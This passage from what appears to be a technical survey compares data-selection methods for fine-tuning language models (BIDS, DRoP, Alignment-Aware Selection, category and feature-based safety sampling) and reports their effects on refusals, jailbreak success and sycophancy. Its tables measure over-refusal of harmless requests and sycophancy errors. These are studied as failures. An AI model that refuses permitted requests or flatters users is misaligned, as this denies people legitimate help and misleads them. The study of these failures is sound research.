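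About two-thirds of BIDS's advantage over random selection came from instruction-following tasks. Normalization and step-by-step selection both seem to help, since the mean was 45.6 without step-by-step selection and 45.0 without either. At a 15% budget, the advantage shrank to 0.4 points. On a Mistral model with a 10% budget, BIDS averaged 42.5, against 41.4 for LESS and 41.0 for random selection.

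All of these benchmarks measure skills rather than safety, and nobody has tested BIDS on refusals or honesty. In principle, BIDS should suit rare behaviors well, because it treats every reference example separately. A single refusal in a large reference set barely affects an average, but BIDS would put it on the same scale as the other examples and favor data that help with it. If the data selected so far made refusals less likely, BIDS would favor candidates that help refusals more strongly in the next round. However, it would also favor data that help with a garbled reference example, and a behavior with no reference example would still have no influence on the selection.

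### Giving more places to the groups with more errors

Equal quotas don't help when the groups are already the same size and some are harder to learn. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes of equal size. They tested several methods of data pruning, which discards the examples that seem least useful.

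One method keeps the images on which a model's predictions vary most during training. With one type of network, it had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods, but it did very badly on the worst class. It removed the most images from classes that were already hard for the model, and when it kept only 10% of the images, some classes had none left.

Vysogorets and colleagues set each class's quota according to how often a first model gets that class wrong. If rₖ is the model's accuracy on class k in held-out data, and d is the share of all images to keep, then the share of class k to keep is

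dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ) / Z

where Z is the model's average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, and the model is right on 90% of one and 60% of the other. To keep half the images overall, the developer would keep 100 from the easier class and 400 from the harder one. If the formula asks for more images than a class has, the method keeps them all and divides the spare places among the other classes.

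The method then chooses examples at random within each class. In a simple model with two classes, the researchers compared this with removing the examples nearest each class's center. Removing the central examples took more from the easier class, as intended, but barely moved the boundary between the classes. Random removal in the same proportions did move the boundary, and the harder class had fewer errors.

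On CIFAR-100, training on all the images gave 35.8% accuracy on the worst class. Training on half of them, selected with these quotas, raised that to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than six points. A method that kept every image and gave more weight to the classes with more errors raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

A developer could set quotas for safety data in much the same way, based on how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. This would avoid one weakness of group DRO, which relies on loss. The loss on a refusal can stay low even after the model has stopped refusing. But bad labels can also cause a high error rate, and adding more examples with bad labels wouldn't lower it.

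### Matching the pool's mixture

Zeng and colleagues, who compared refusals and sycophancy across ordinary selectors, also tried to correct the changes they found. Their Alignment-Aware Selection starts with the scores from an ordinary selector and chooses the set S that maximizes

Σᵢ score(xᵢ) + λ · c(S) − ρ · ‖μ(S) − μ(P)‖²

Here c(S) rewards variety, and λ and ρ set the strength of each term. The last term penalizes departing from the pool P. The vector μ lists the share of examples with each attribute, such as refusing directly, hedging, giving a long answer or agreeing with the user's premise.

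In practice, the method adds one example at a time and adjusts each candidate's score. If refusals make up 4% of the pool and 6% of the selection so far, the next refusal's score drops by 2ρ · 0.02, or 0.04ρ. If they make up 2% of the selection, its score rises by the same amount. The penalty therefore pulls the selection toward the pool's proportions, but a high enough score can override it.

These are the results at a 10% budget, with the quality selector supplying the scores:

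| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Alignment-aware | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

The penalty removed most of the over-refusal and most of the extra refusals of harmful requests that quality selection had added, and it barely lowered the task score. On all three measures of behavior, the model ended up close to the one trained on random data. Matching the pool should have this effect, since a random selection has the pool's mixture on average.

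Balancing topics alone reduced the drift score, the combined measure of behavioral change, only from 0.36 to 0.29. Balancing style reduced it to 0.21, balancing refusals to 0.18, and the full method to 0.13. The scale of these scores is doubtful, as before, but their order makes sense because topics don't separate refusals from compliant answers.

Matching the pool also keeps rare behaviors as rare as they already are. If one example in 1,000 corrects a false premise, the target is one in 1,000. The squared penalty does little to enforce even that target. Dropping these examples completely would add about 0.001² · ρ, or 0.000001ρ, to the penalty. Letting long answers rise from 30% to 40% of the data would add about 0.01ρ, ten thousand times as much.

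The method also matches each attribute separately, so a selection could have the right shares of refusals and Swahili text yet contain no refusals in Swahili.

The formula would work with a different target. A developer could replace the pool's mixture with a chosen one, make each combination of language and behavior its own attribute, and divide each squared difference by the group's target share so that small groups count for more. Zeng and colleagues tested none of these changes.

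### Covering the kinds of harm

A developer can also set a separate quota for safety data, so that refusals don't compete with ordinary examples. The developer must then choose which safety examples to include. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

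They had a language model label each safety example by type of harm, using categories from an existing dataset, and drew equally from each category. In a second version, which they call behavior-aware, they did the same but used only examples in which the response refuses a harmful request. The rest of the pool included safe answers to harmless questions and even unnecessary refusals. A separate model scored the harm in each fine-tuned model's responses from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

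| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Refusals only, equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Without safety examples, the score was 2.37. Careful sampling helped most with 100 to 250 examples, but the number of examples mattered more. The model trained on 250 random examples was safer than the one trained on 150 carefully chosen ones.

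This test may overstate the method's benefit because its prompts come from the same dataset as the harm categories. But results were similar on a separate benchmark. With 150 examples, attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with random sampling, 23.4% with equal categories and 20.4% with refusals only. The sampling method also beat random selection on four other models.

Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added more safety examples, which is a reason to prefer a small, varied set. A set containing only refusals of harmful requests also leaves out similar-looking harmless requests, which could teach a model when not to refuse.

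### Covering features inside the model

Categories written by people can be too coarse. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as biological weapons or financial fraud.

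The researchers counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on ordinary instructions. They then selected prompts one at a time, each time adding the one that activated the most new safety features per word. Without the per-word adjustment, the method favored long prompts, which were often jailbreaks.

To test the method, they chose 1,200 prompts from a safety dataset in five ways and fine-tuned the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two benchmarks:

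| Selection | S-Eval, plain requests | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, plain requests | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Representatives of clusters by meaning | 7.5% | 24.4% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| Fewest safety features | 6.8% | 26.4% | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| Most safety features | 9.3% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Most safety features per word | 6.4% | 17.3% | 2.2% | 10.0% |

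Covering more features per word greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks. On plain requests, deliberately covering the fewest features worked almost as well, so coverage doesn't explain the improvement there.

Li and colleagues' final dataset pairs 1,200 harmful prompts with 1,200 harmless ones that sound harmful, a balance the researchers set by hand. After training on both, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and refused 27.7% of harmless requests, averaged over several benchmarks. These rates were 2.1% and 56.5% after training on 2,400 harmful prompts alone, and 27.4% and 18.1% after training on 2,400 harmless prompts alone. Compared with using only harmful prompts, the even split reduced over-refusal much more than it increased unsafe answers.

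Developers who use the features don't have to name every kind of harm, but the features are identified using safety prompts, so a behavior missing from those prompts is unlikely to be flagged as safety-related. Some flagged features were also irrelevant, such as one for health statistics.

Coverage methods can work against rare behaviors. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects response pairs for preference training so that they cover different directions in a model's internal representations. Each direction is the difference between the better and the worse response in a pair. The method keeps 30,000 of 259,000 pairs and favors directions not yet in the selection. But for directions specific to one dataset, it gives less weight to pairs that are unusual within that dataset to suppress noise, and a pair that teaches a rare behavior could easily be mistaken for noise.

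### How large should a quota be?

These methods set their quotas in different ways, and the choice matters most for the rarest groups. Suppose a pool has 9,000 mathematics problems, 900 coding problems and 100 refusals, and the budget is 1,000. The model fails on 20% of mathematics and coding problems and on 40% of the requests it should refuse:

| Rule | Mathematics | Coding | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
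| In proportion to the pool | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| DRoP's error-based formula | 891 | 89 | 20 |
| Equal numbers, as far as the pool allows | 450 | 450 | 100 |

The error-based rule doubles the number of refusals, but they remain scarce because the formula starts from each group's original size. Taking equal numbers from each group would use every refusal and halve the mathematics data. None of the three rules accounts for how much harm a failure would do, so the developer has to judge that.

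The number of groups grows quickly when a developer tries to cover combinations of attributes. Combining the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested with 14 kinds of harm, and with both harmful and harmless requests, gives 644 groups. A minimum of ten examples per group would require 6,440 examples, over two and a half times as many as in Pham and colleagues' entire safety pool. These minimums would still not cover a behavior that nobody thought to list.

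A quota also controls the number of examples but not their quality. Agrawal and colleagues warn that requiring equal numbers from every domain can give too much weight to noisy domains. The risk is greatest when a group is so small that the selector has to keep every example. If a pool has 40 refusals in Hausa and 30 are bad translations, a minimum of 40 guarantees that the model will train on all 30.
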